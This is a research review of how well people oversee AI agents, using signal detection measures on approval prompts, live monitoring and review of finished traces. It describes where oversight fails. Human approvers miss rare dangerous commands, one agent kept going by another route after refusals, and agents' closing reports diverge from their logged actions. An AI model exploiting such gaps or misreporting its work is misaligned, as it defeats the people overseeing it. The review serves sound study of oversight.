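The theory assumes that every action gives the operator some impression of danger, and that this impression is stronger on average for harmful actions. Some harmless actions still look more dangerous than some harmful ones. The operator refuses an action when the impression is stronger than a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of harmful and harmless actions. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off.

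d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the operator refuses harmful and harmless actions equally often. A positive c means the operator is reluctant to refuse, and a negative c means the operator is inclined to refuse. Gaube and colleagues note that an overseer's reading of the evidence depends partly on prior beliefs and on how bad the consequences of errors and interventions seem, and both can move the cut-off.

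In this invented example, two operators each judge 100 actions, 10 of them harmful:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 36 of 90 | 3 of 90 |
| d′ | 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.5 | 0.25 + 1.83 = 2.1 |
| c | −0.5 | 0.8 |

Operator A catches more harmful actions than B but is worse at telling them from harmless ones. The model predicts that B would catch 97% of harmful actions if B blocked 40% of harmless ones, as A does, and that A would catch 38% of harmful actions if A blocked 3% of harmless ones, as B does.

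Prevalence affects what share of refusals are justified, although it doesn't appear in either formula. In the example, 20% of A's refusals and 67% of B's stop harmful actions. If only 1% of actions were harmful and both operators kept the same rates, the figures would fall to about 2% for A and 15% for B. An operator whose refusals are wrong 98 times out of 100 will probably soon start refusing less readily.

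B has the higher d′, but a company may still do better with A. For every 100 actions in the example, A stops three more harmful ones than B and wrongly blocks 33 more harmless ones, so A is the better choice if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1% of actions were harmful, a miss would have to be more than 121 times as bad.

The example is also too small to show that B really discriminates better. With only 10 harmful actions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in d′ runs from about −0.9 to 2.0. With ten times as many actions of both kinds, it would run from about 0.1 to 1.0.

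An operator who catches everything causes a different problem, because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction:

corrected hit rate = (hits + 0.5) / (number of harmful items + 1)

Researchers adjust the false-alarm rate in the same way. After the adjustment, an operator who catches 10 out of 10 has a hit rate of 95%, and one who catches 100 out of 100 has a hit rate of 99.5%. Researchers should therefore compare near-perfect operators only if they judged the same number of items.

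These formulas also assume that impressions of harmful actions vary as much as impressions of harmless ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes this assumption about people who accept or reject an AI's recommendations. The assumption may not hold for approval prompts, since harmful commands range from wiping a disk to running a script with one altered line. If it doesn't, d′ changes when the operator becomes more cautious, even if the operator's ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones stays the same. Researchers can check the assumption by asking operators how confident they are in each decision and calculating hits and false alarms at several levels of confidence.

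### Four approval screens

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* to calculate both measures. They studied requests that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so only the file's history shows that the agent is about to break the instruction.

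Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them on malicious requests. Each of the four screens had its own group of 20 people.

| What the screen showed | Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 57% | 10% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 23 seconds |
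| Also the user's instructions and a full history | 68% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, joined into a statement of the consequence | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 33 seconds |

People with more information also blocked more harmless requests, so they caught more malicious ones partly because they were more willing to refuse. But most of the increase seems to come from better judgement. Based on its d′, the last group would still have caught about 65% of the malicious requests if it had blocked only 8% of the harmless ones, compared with 45% for the first group.

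The evidence that the consequence statement itself helped is weaker. After adjustment, people who saw it approved malicious requests 7.9 percentage points less often than people who saw the same facts as a plain history, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. Each group approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

The better screens take longer to read. At the median speeds, a developer who gets 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them with the last screen and 27 with the first. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers judged only 12 prompts, so the study can't show whether people would keep reading so carefully.

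### A browser game with frequent threats

The scalex.dev game has far more data, from over 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, but it was much less controlled. The average player missed one threat in three.

Luck probably explains much of why 35% of players caught every threat. About 34% of the commands were threats, so a typical play contained only three or four. If every player had a two-thirds chance of catching each threat, about 30% would catch all of them in a play with three threats.

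Comparing types of threat is more informative, since players faced them in the same game and under the same time pressure. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, but 35% of commands that read files containing credentials such as cloud passwords. They missed the three commands that hid an attack behind a familiar script name, including "npm run analyze", 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that send out data or run hostile code.

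Players also blocked many safe commands that look dangerous. They refused "rm -rf dist/" 45% of the time, although it only deletes old build files. It looks like the notorious "rm -rf /", which deletes everything. This suggests that many players reacted to how a command looked rather than working out what it did.

The overall miss rate is weak evidence of how people perform in ordinary work. Players chose to take part, knew that threats were coming and could lose only points. Some may have played many times, so the 40,000 plays may represent fewer than 40,000 people. The answer key is also open to dispute. Players split almost evenly over a command that displays the settings file ".zshrc", which is harmless unless the developer keeps passwords or access keys in it. The game's author agrees that several other prompts were ambiguous too. Nobody can calculate d′ from the published results because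 scalex.dev gives no overall false-alarm rate.

### One dangerous command in a long session

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, threats were rare and unannounced. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused the one dangerous command in their session 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic also compared the decisions case by case. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check had allowed, or about 5%, which is even lower than their overall rate. Because the testers missed nearly everything the check missed, using both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the check alone.

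Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible reason, and the automatic check's steady results suggest that the later commands were no harder to recognise. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised session length or the position of the dangerous prompt. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who always clicked fastest and would have done badly at any point. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers the 5% is based on.

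Nobody can calculate the testers' d′ without a false-alarm rate. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, their d′ was about 0.8, which means they could recognise danger to some extent but were very reluctant to refuse. If they refused 10%, it was about 0.2, which means they could hardly tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. Counting refusals of the ordinary prompts in the same sessions would provide the false-alarm rate.

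Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in normal use, and argues that many must be clicking without reading. That may be true, but the figure is weak evidence for it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 1% were dangerous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions against reading repeated approval as trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, perhaps because they read plans more carefully than commands, or because they find more in them to disagree with.

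Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the automatic check had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 actions from employees' real work and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. These figures come from an earlier test on different actions, so researchers can't combine the 0.4% with the 89% to get a reliable d′.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because the check lets its agent work longer without stopping. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the check on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed dangerous actions far more often than Anthropic had reported for ordinary use.

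An approval test also leaves out people who have turned the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, so there was no prompt to misjudge.

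### Why the miss rates differ so much

The game's players missed about a third of the threats, and Anthropic's testers missed 86%. Anthropic describes its commands as clearly dangerous, and the game's players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive threats. The gap is therefore wider when similar threats are compared, so the choice of threats doesn't explain it.

The warning probably explains part of the difference. The players were looking for attacks, while the testers were trying to get through a coding task. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), 303 people carried out everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had taken over, and only 8.6% noticed. Knowing about the risks in general doesn't seem to have the same effect as knowing that an attack is coming. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 73% of developers knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents,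 but they did not report approving actions more carefully than the other developers did.

Prevalence could explain much of the rest, even if the testers were just as able to recognise danger. The cut-off with the lowest expected cost is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

where p is the prevalence. Take an operator with a d′ of 2 who considers both errors equally costly. At a prevalence of 34%, the best cut-off catches 75% of the threats. At 1%, it catches only 10%, because almost every alarming command turns out to be harmless. If the operator considers a miss 50 times as costly as a false alarm, the best cut-off at 1% again catches about 75%. Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little reason to think a miss would cost them anything. They may not have reasoned like this, but a fall in hits as large as the one between the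 two studies doesn't require any loss of ability.

Experiments on visual search show a similar effect. Wolfe and colleagues, the first to examine it closely, found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in trained people, including radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. The problem matters in practice because prevalence is well below 1% in cancer screening and baggage checks (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*).

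When targets are rare, people usually raise fewer false alarms as well, which indicates a change of criterion. But *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they also look at fewer objects in each image. The equivalent for approval prompts would be a developer who no longer reads the second half of a command. People can't recognise what they haven't looked at, so telling them to refuse more readily won't fully solve the problem.

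The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only one, which mixed in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. A company could similarly insert fake dangerous commands among the real prompts, but it shouldn't assume this will work better than adding a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

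The remaining difference is session length. A player made about ten decisions, while some testers had seen more than 50 prompts before the dangerous one. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews how people detect fewer brief signals the longer they keep watch. Research on this decline goes back to laboratory studies that Mackworth published in 1948. Since the early 1960s, researchers have debated whether people lose sensitivity, become more reluctant to report a signal, or both.

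The cause of a falling hit rate matters because a break may restore lost sensitivity, while a change in rewards may be enough to correct a reluctance to report. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, argue that the hit rate alone can't distinguish the two, and that many common vigilance tests produce too few false alarms to calculate d′ reliably. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites an argument that much of the decline is a change of criterion. But in an 18-minute test in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, sensitivity itself fell by about 1.1 standard deviations between the first and last blocks, and by only 0.4 among people who received regular feedback on their performance. Anthropic published only hit rates for early and late prompts, so the drop from 17% to 5% could have either cause.

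These two studies differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. Researchers could find out by randomly varying whether testers receive a warning, whether 2% or 34% of the commands are dangerous, and whether the command testers are judged on comes early or late. That would take eight groups, all judged on the same commands.

### Scoring a person who watches

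Vigilance experiments resemble live monitoring more than they resemble approval prompts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that people in those experiments look for signals that soon disappear, while a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. An approval prompt also stays until the person answers it, but a line in a scrolling log moves out of view whether or not anyone has responded.

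Monitoring is harder to score than approval because, without prompts, it isn't obvious what counts as one decision. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions in an hour, five of them harmful. An operator stops three of the harmful actions and interrupts five harmless ones. The five harmful actions and the five interrupted harmless ones all fall in different minutes. If researchers treat each action as a decision, the false-alarm rate is 5 out of 595 and d′ is 2.6. If they treat each minute as a decision, the rate is 5 out of 55 and d′ is 1.6, even though the operator did the same thing. Researchers should choose the unit before the test and also report false alarms per hour, which don't depend on the unit.

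Researchers also have to decide when an intervention counts as a hit. It should come after the first visible sign of trouble and before the damage is done, since an intervention before any sign can only be a lucky guess. Even a timely refusal may not prevent the harm. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, but the agent continued by another route. So researchers should let the test run for a few more steps after a refusal and check whether the agent causes the harm anyway.

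A test that contains only visible failures will probably overstate how much people catch, because a visible failure prompts them to pay attention. In a preparatory study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants often decided whether to look further by whether the result visibly worked. The programming tasks in the main study were therefore designed to include both failures with an outward sign and silent ones.

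### When to ask for confirmation

An agent can pause at chosen points and ask the user whether its work so far is right, so that the user doesn't have to watch it constantly. Asking after every step would save the user little or no effort over doing the job by hand, but an agent that asks only at the end may have built many steps on an early mistake.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this as a problem of saving time. Their model assumes that a user who finds something wrong goes back to the last confirmed step, inspects the following steps one by one until the first error appears, and tells the agent how to correct it. The agent then redoes the work from there. For each possible next check, the model calculates

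expected time = time to check + (chance of no error × time for the remaining steps) + (average time to find, correct and redo an error and then finish, weighted by the chance of a first error at each step)

An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks with the lowest total. In one example from the paper, an agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right, 90% for the third and 85% for each of the last two. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the model schedules checks after the second and third steps and then none until the end.

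The researchers tested the model with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end, in a balanced order. The scheduled checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%). The overall significance test treats 144 pairs of trials as independent, although they came from 48 people. But there was also a clear reduction of 17% in the shopping task alone, where each person counts once.

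The time saved depended on when the agent made its error. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they added 4.5% to the time, because the user had first confirmed a series of correct steps.

This is good evidence that well-placed checks can save time on work that an agent can redo. It doesn't show that such checks help people catch more errors, because Zhou and colleagues measured time in their experiment and assumed in their model that users notice any error at a check. In their preparatory study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials. They also assumed that every error can be repaired, but a deleted database may not be recoverable.

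More frequent checks could even make users less attentive, because each check would be less likely to turn up an error. The image-editing task had 12 steps, and the agent was assumed in the model to get each one right 91% of the time. A user who checks only at the end would then find an error in about 68% of tasks, while one who checks every step would find an error in only about 9% of checks. The research on rare targets suggests that the user who checks every step would miss more of the errors.

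### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Web pages can be designed to mislead both an agent and the person watching it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested 16 manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data or a false claim that a product is nearly sold out. Their 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing the other eight. They could let a recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip it to show they disagreed. Nobody told them the study was about manipulation.

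On average across the 16 designs, participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they watched the agent. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in only 10, with four ties and two declines. Each figure in the table comes from about 11 people, so one person changes it by roughly nine percentage points.

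The improvement may come more from the agent than from the people watching it. Tang and colleagues had earlier tested Operator without a person, and it avoided 11 of the manipulations by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those 11, participants could avoid the manipulation by letting the recording play, and 98% of those watching avoided it, compared with 90% of those who worked alone. The gain was larger on the five where Operator had left the decision to the user, from 33% when working alone to 54% when watching, but people watching still fell for the manipulation almost half the time.

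Watching also seems to have narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they watched and 59% of those they did themselves. Several admitted they had looked only at the product the agent picked. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made its choices, because the screen showed its actions but not its reasons.

Participants often avoided a manipulation by abandoning the task when the agent did something unexpected. Every page in the study contained a manipulation, so Tang and colleagues couldn't measure how often people would stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong. To separate the participants' contribution from the agent's, researchers would also have to score the recordings with nobody intervening.

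## Reviewing an agent's finished work

Many people give an agent a task so that they can do something else while it runs. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back to review the result. By then it is too late to block any of the agent's actions, and the reviewer has to judge the answer mainly from the agent's trace.

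### What a trace contains

Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent in those studies, leaves a fairly full trace that includes the user's request, the agent's plan, a line of text for each action, a summary of each group of actions, regular screenshots and a final answer.

A full trace is hard to check because most of it has no bearing on the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs of web agents. The agents took an average of 12.3 steps per run, and only 3.1 of those (25%) contained anything a reviewer would need to verify the answer. The rest were failed attempts, abandoned searches and routine steps such as loading a home page. Sorting the steps took two researchers about 20 hours.

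A summary is quicker to read but leaves out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing reports with logs of their actions, from a collection of 5,851 sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, which isn't necessarily a fault, since few developers want to read about every file the agent opened. The share was no lower in sessions that a developer later had to correct, so a report that omits a lot is not a useful warning sign. The further an agent departed from its original plan, the more closely its report tended to resemble that plan, relative to what the agent had done. This comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading or writing files, so it doesn't prove that the reports were false.

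Neither format makes it easy to see what the agent failed to do. When participants asked Magentic-UI for every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, most of the wrong lists came from runs in which it never scrolled down to the appetizer section. The trace doesn't list steps the agent didn't take. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with coding agents, whose changes can look plausible while omitting something the user asked for.

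### Missed errors with the original trace

Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting the tuna recipes, and working out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, or try again.

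Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together failed 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them found the correct answer. Researchers should therefore score separately whether people notice an error and whether they correct it.

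The study had no condition in which the agent worked alone, so the failure rates don't show whether the participants improved its results.

### Three shorter displays

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then made three shorter displays by hand: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written answer with links to screenshots, and a specification. The specification listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had apparently met. It also listed the assumptions behind the answer, such as that the family would bring no guests. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study, judged finished answers with these displays and could still open the full trace.

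| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

People did best with the specification, but this is weak evidence that it is the best design. Each display had its own tasks and only two wrong answers, so the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to find. People also spent over two minutes longer per task with it, which could explain part of the difference.

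Six participants said they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process had seemed reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan, go to the right website and still read the wrong price. The flowchart drew the most attention to the process, which may be why people caught the fewest errors with it. The specification hid the process, but participants found it disconnected from what the agent had done and went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays.

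### The controlled comparison

For the final study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. A reviewer could click on a requirement to jump to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants used both this interface and the original one in a crossover design. Each person judged four answers with each interface, half of them wrong, and had a soft deadline of five minutes for each answer.

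| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy with the two interfaces differs by only two judgements. If we treat all the judgements as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 percentage points worse with the new interface to 21 points better. Researchers would need about 1,700 judgements with each interface to reliably detect a true difference of this size. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accordingly report no meaningful effect on accuracy.

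Counts derived from the published averages show that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct judgements therefore came entirely from right answers that people no longer rejected. That would save a company some unnecessary rework but wouldn't stop any more errors. The researchers suggest that one reason the interfaces performed so similarly is that participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves.

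The paper also reports that people found errors faster with the new interface. The average time to catch an error fell from 271 to 230 seconds, but the confidence interval for this effect includes zero. The comparison also covers only the errors that people caught, so it has the same selection problem as averaging the times of solved searches alone.

Comparing times on all the wrong answers, whether or not people caught them, is safer. The published averages are 262 seconds with the original interface and 232 with the new one. On right answers, the time rose slightly, from 204 to 211 seconds. So the gain on wrong answers doesn't come entirely from counting only the ones people caught, but a rough 95% interval for the difference still runs from 71 seconds faster to 11 seconds slower.

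### Confidence in missed errors

The increase in confidence is more worrying because it was largest when people accepted a wrong answer. However, this result is based on 11 missed errors with each interface, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero.

When people accepted an answer using the original interface, their average confidence was 5.05 if the answer was right and 3.64 if it was wrong. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. A company that sent the cases its reviewers were unsure about to a colleague could have caught some of the missed errors with the original interface, but reviewers' confidence would have been little help in finding them with the new one.

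The ticks may be part of the cause. The researchers had marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. An error in the trace could therefore appear in the summary as a green tick, which looked like the result of an independent check.

An automated check could make similar mistakes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an AI model to judge whether the logs supported the claims in agents' reports, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims they found unsupported. They did not use the model's verdicts to draw conclusions about how often reports were false.

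### How to score confidence

If reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 7, researchers can tell whether it rose but not whether it is too high, because a 6 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. Researchers can instead ask reviewers for the probability that the agent's answer is correct. Reviewers are well calibrated if these probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers they rate at 80% are correct.

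The Brier score measures how far the probabilities are from the truth:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the reviewer's probability that the answer is correct, and o is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. In this invented example, two reviewers judge the same five answers and accept any that they rate above 50%:

| Agent's answer | Reviewer A | Squared error | Reviewer B | Squared error |
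|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Correct | 80% | 0.04 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Correct | 70% | 0.09 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Wrong | 20% | 0.04 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Wrong | 60% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.90 |
| **Average** | | **0.11** | | **0.22** |

Both reviewers are right four times out of five and miss the same error, but B's Brier score is twice as high because B was almost certain of the wrong answer. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, and B's one confident mistake leaves B only a little better than that.

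Reviewers also get their best expected Brier score by reporting their true confidence. A reviewer who believes that an answer has a 70% chance of being correct can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 by reporting 100%.

Calibration alone isn't enough. If 60% of an agent's answers are correct, a reviewer who says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a good answer from a bad one. When errors are rare, a reviewer can also get a good Brier score while confidently accepting every error, including dangerous ones. If 1% of answers are wrong and the reviewer gives every answer a 99% chance of being correct, the score is about 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0.

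Researchers should therefore report confidence on missed errors separately. A reviewer who has doubts may run another test or ask a colleague, which a confident reviewer probably won't do. But the average confidence on missed errors can mislead, because it can rise when a tool improves. If a better display helps people catch the errors they were unsure about, only their confident mistakes remain in the average. The share of all wrong answers that reviewers accept with at least 90% confidence avoids this problem, because its denominator includes the wrong answers they catch.

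### Other ways to show the evidence

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with HANSEL, a tool that uses an AI model to pick out the web pages an agent relied on. HANSEL shows them as live pages with the agent's search settings in place and the key passages highlighted. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, with up to five minutes for each. They alternated between HANSEL and a standard display with links to the agent's sources, and could see the agent's full trace with both. If an answer was wrong, they had to submit the correct one.

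HANSEL saved participants about 45 seconds per task. This estimate covers every attempt, successful or not, so it is better evidence of a speed gain than the Magentic-UI study's figure, which covers only caught errors. Participants submitted the correct answer in 46 of 56 attempts with HANSEL and 42 of 56 with the standard display, which is not a significant difference. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the correct answer in 19 of 28 attempts with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with the standard display.

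Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. HANSEL may have justified some of that increase, but participants gave only a few more correct answers, which seems too few to justify all of it. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, without examining whether those actions were right. The tool also found only 86% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence, so someone who relies on its selection will sometimes miss a page that matters.

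Better displays can help people catch more errors in some kinds of work. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 people looked for errors in an AI model's step-by-step reasoning. They found 73.5% of the errors with plain text and 85.6% with an interactive graph, and were about seven seconds faster with the graph. This may be easier than checking a web agent's work, because a reader can follow the whole argument on the screen, while a web agent's error may concern a page it never opened.

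A higher detection rate also doesn't show that reviewers have improved overall, because they may be rejecting more sound work too. Guo and colleagues had AI models review coding agents' work and gave them structured but unverified evidence. The models caught more defects but also rejected more sound work. When they received results from the official tests instead, five of the six models improved on both measures. People may react differently, but the experiment suggests that the reliability of evidence matters more than its structure. Guo and colleagues note that such tests aren't available in real use.

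How much a new display seems to help depends on the baseline. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) compares its tool with an agent that changes the spreadsheet directly and then writes a summary, whereas HANSEL's baseline included the full trace. A tool could easily beat a summary alone without being better than a full trace.

### Reviewing code written by AI

Developers say they are stricter with code written by AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code. If they still had doubts about a change, 44% said they would block it if AI had written it, compared with 19% if a person had.

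Experiments give less reason to think that this caution catches more faults. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which participants saw the labels. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements suggested that they read them no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers deliberately didn't score whether participants found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

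Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes to code. Labelling a change as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. Researchers who compare reviews of human and AI code should therefore use code of similar complexity, or they may mistake the effect of complexity for a reaction to AI.

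Reviewers can also lose time to AI suggestions they didn't ask for. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports randomised trials in which an AI model wrote patches in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw the patches, because they felt responsible for checking them. In a later trial, the software collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen, and the slowdown disappeared. Review times don't measure how many bad patches the reviewers had been catching, so they can't establish whether collapsing the patches was an improvement.

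Passing tests may also falsely reassure reviewers. *Looks Fine to Me* offers a way to measure this because it includes both visible failures, which the tests shown to reviewers expose, and silent failures, which those tests miss. If reviewers catch only the visible failures, they are relying on the tests and adding little through their own inspection.

### When the reviewer's standard changes

All these scores treat each answer as either right or wrong, but reviewers often don't judge answers that way. One participant in the Magentic-UI studies noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". Others changed what they wanted once they saw the results. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price.

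An answer key can contain debatable assumptions too. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took their later tasks from an existing benchmark. The benchmark's answer to one question about shipping prices assumes that the parcel isn't going to a home address, because checking the home delivery price would take an extra click. A reviewer who assumed a home delivery and rejected that answer would have lost a point for a reasonable decision.

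*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people who grade AI outputs revise their criteria as they see more outputs, which it calls "criteria drift". However, according to *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), several tools for checking automated grading require users to state their criteria at the start.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether reviewers' standards really change or reviewers are only reacting to the outputs in front of them. The answer affects which judgements researchers should trust. Later judgements are probably better if reviewers are working out what they need, but earlier ones are probably better if reviewers are getting used to a mediocre agent.

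An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could show good outputs to half the reviewers and poor ones to the other half, then give everyone the same ten outputs. If the two groups judged those ten differently, the earlier outputs must have influenced their standards. Repeating a few early items at the end of a session would also show how far each person's standard had moved.

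Researchers should also ask reviewers to write down their requirements before they open the result, and to note any changes afterwards. They can then score each decision against both the answer key and the reviewer's own requirements. It is just as important to ask what reviewers noticed, because researchers can't tell from the decision alone whether someone who accepted a list with a missing recipe chose to accept the omission or failed to notice it.

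## Comparing the assisted operator with the person alone and the machine alone

A new display may help reviewers catch more errors and still leave them less accurate than an automatic check alone. To detect this, researchers have to test the person and the machine separately as well as together. Anthropic tested its paid testers and its automatic check separately, then calculated what the two would have stopped together, but people may decide differently after seeing a machine's verdict.

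### Four conditions and two kinds of gain

A full comparison has four parts:

| Condition | Why researchers need it |
|---|---|
| Person with a plain tool | Shows what people can do without the new tool |
| Person with the new tool | Shows joint performance |
| Automation alone | Shows whether the person adds anything |
| Expert or answer key | Shows which decisions are right and how much room for improvement is left |

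The people and the machine should get the same items and information. The developers should also set up the machine as well as they can, because any team looks good compared with a badly configured machine.

Researchers can then calculate two differences:

assistance gain = joint performance − person alone
team gain = joint performance − the better of person alone and machine alone

The first can be positive while the second is negative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people used an AI with the same accuracy on different tasks. Two of them turned out like this:

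| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Assistance gain | Team gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI helped people a lot with the hotel reviews, but they would have done even better by accepting all its answers. For every 100 reviews, they overturned four more of its right answers than its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, which would explain the better result with birds.

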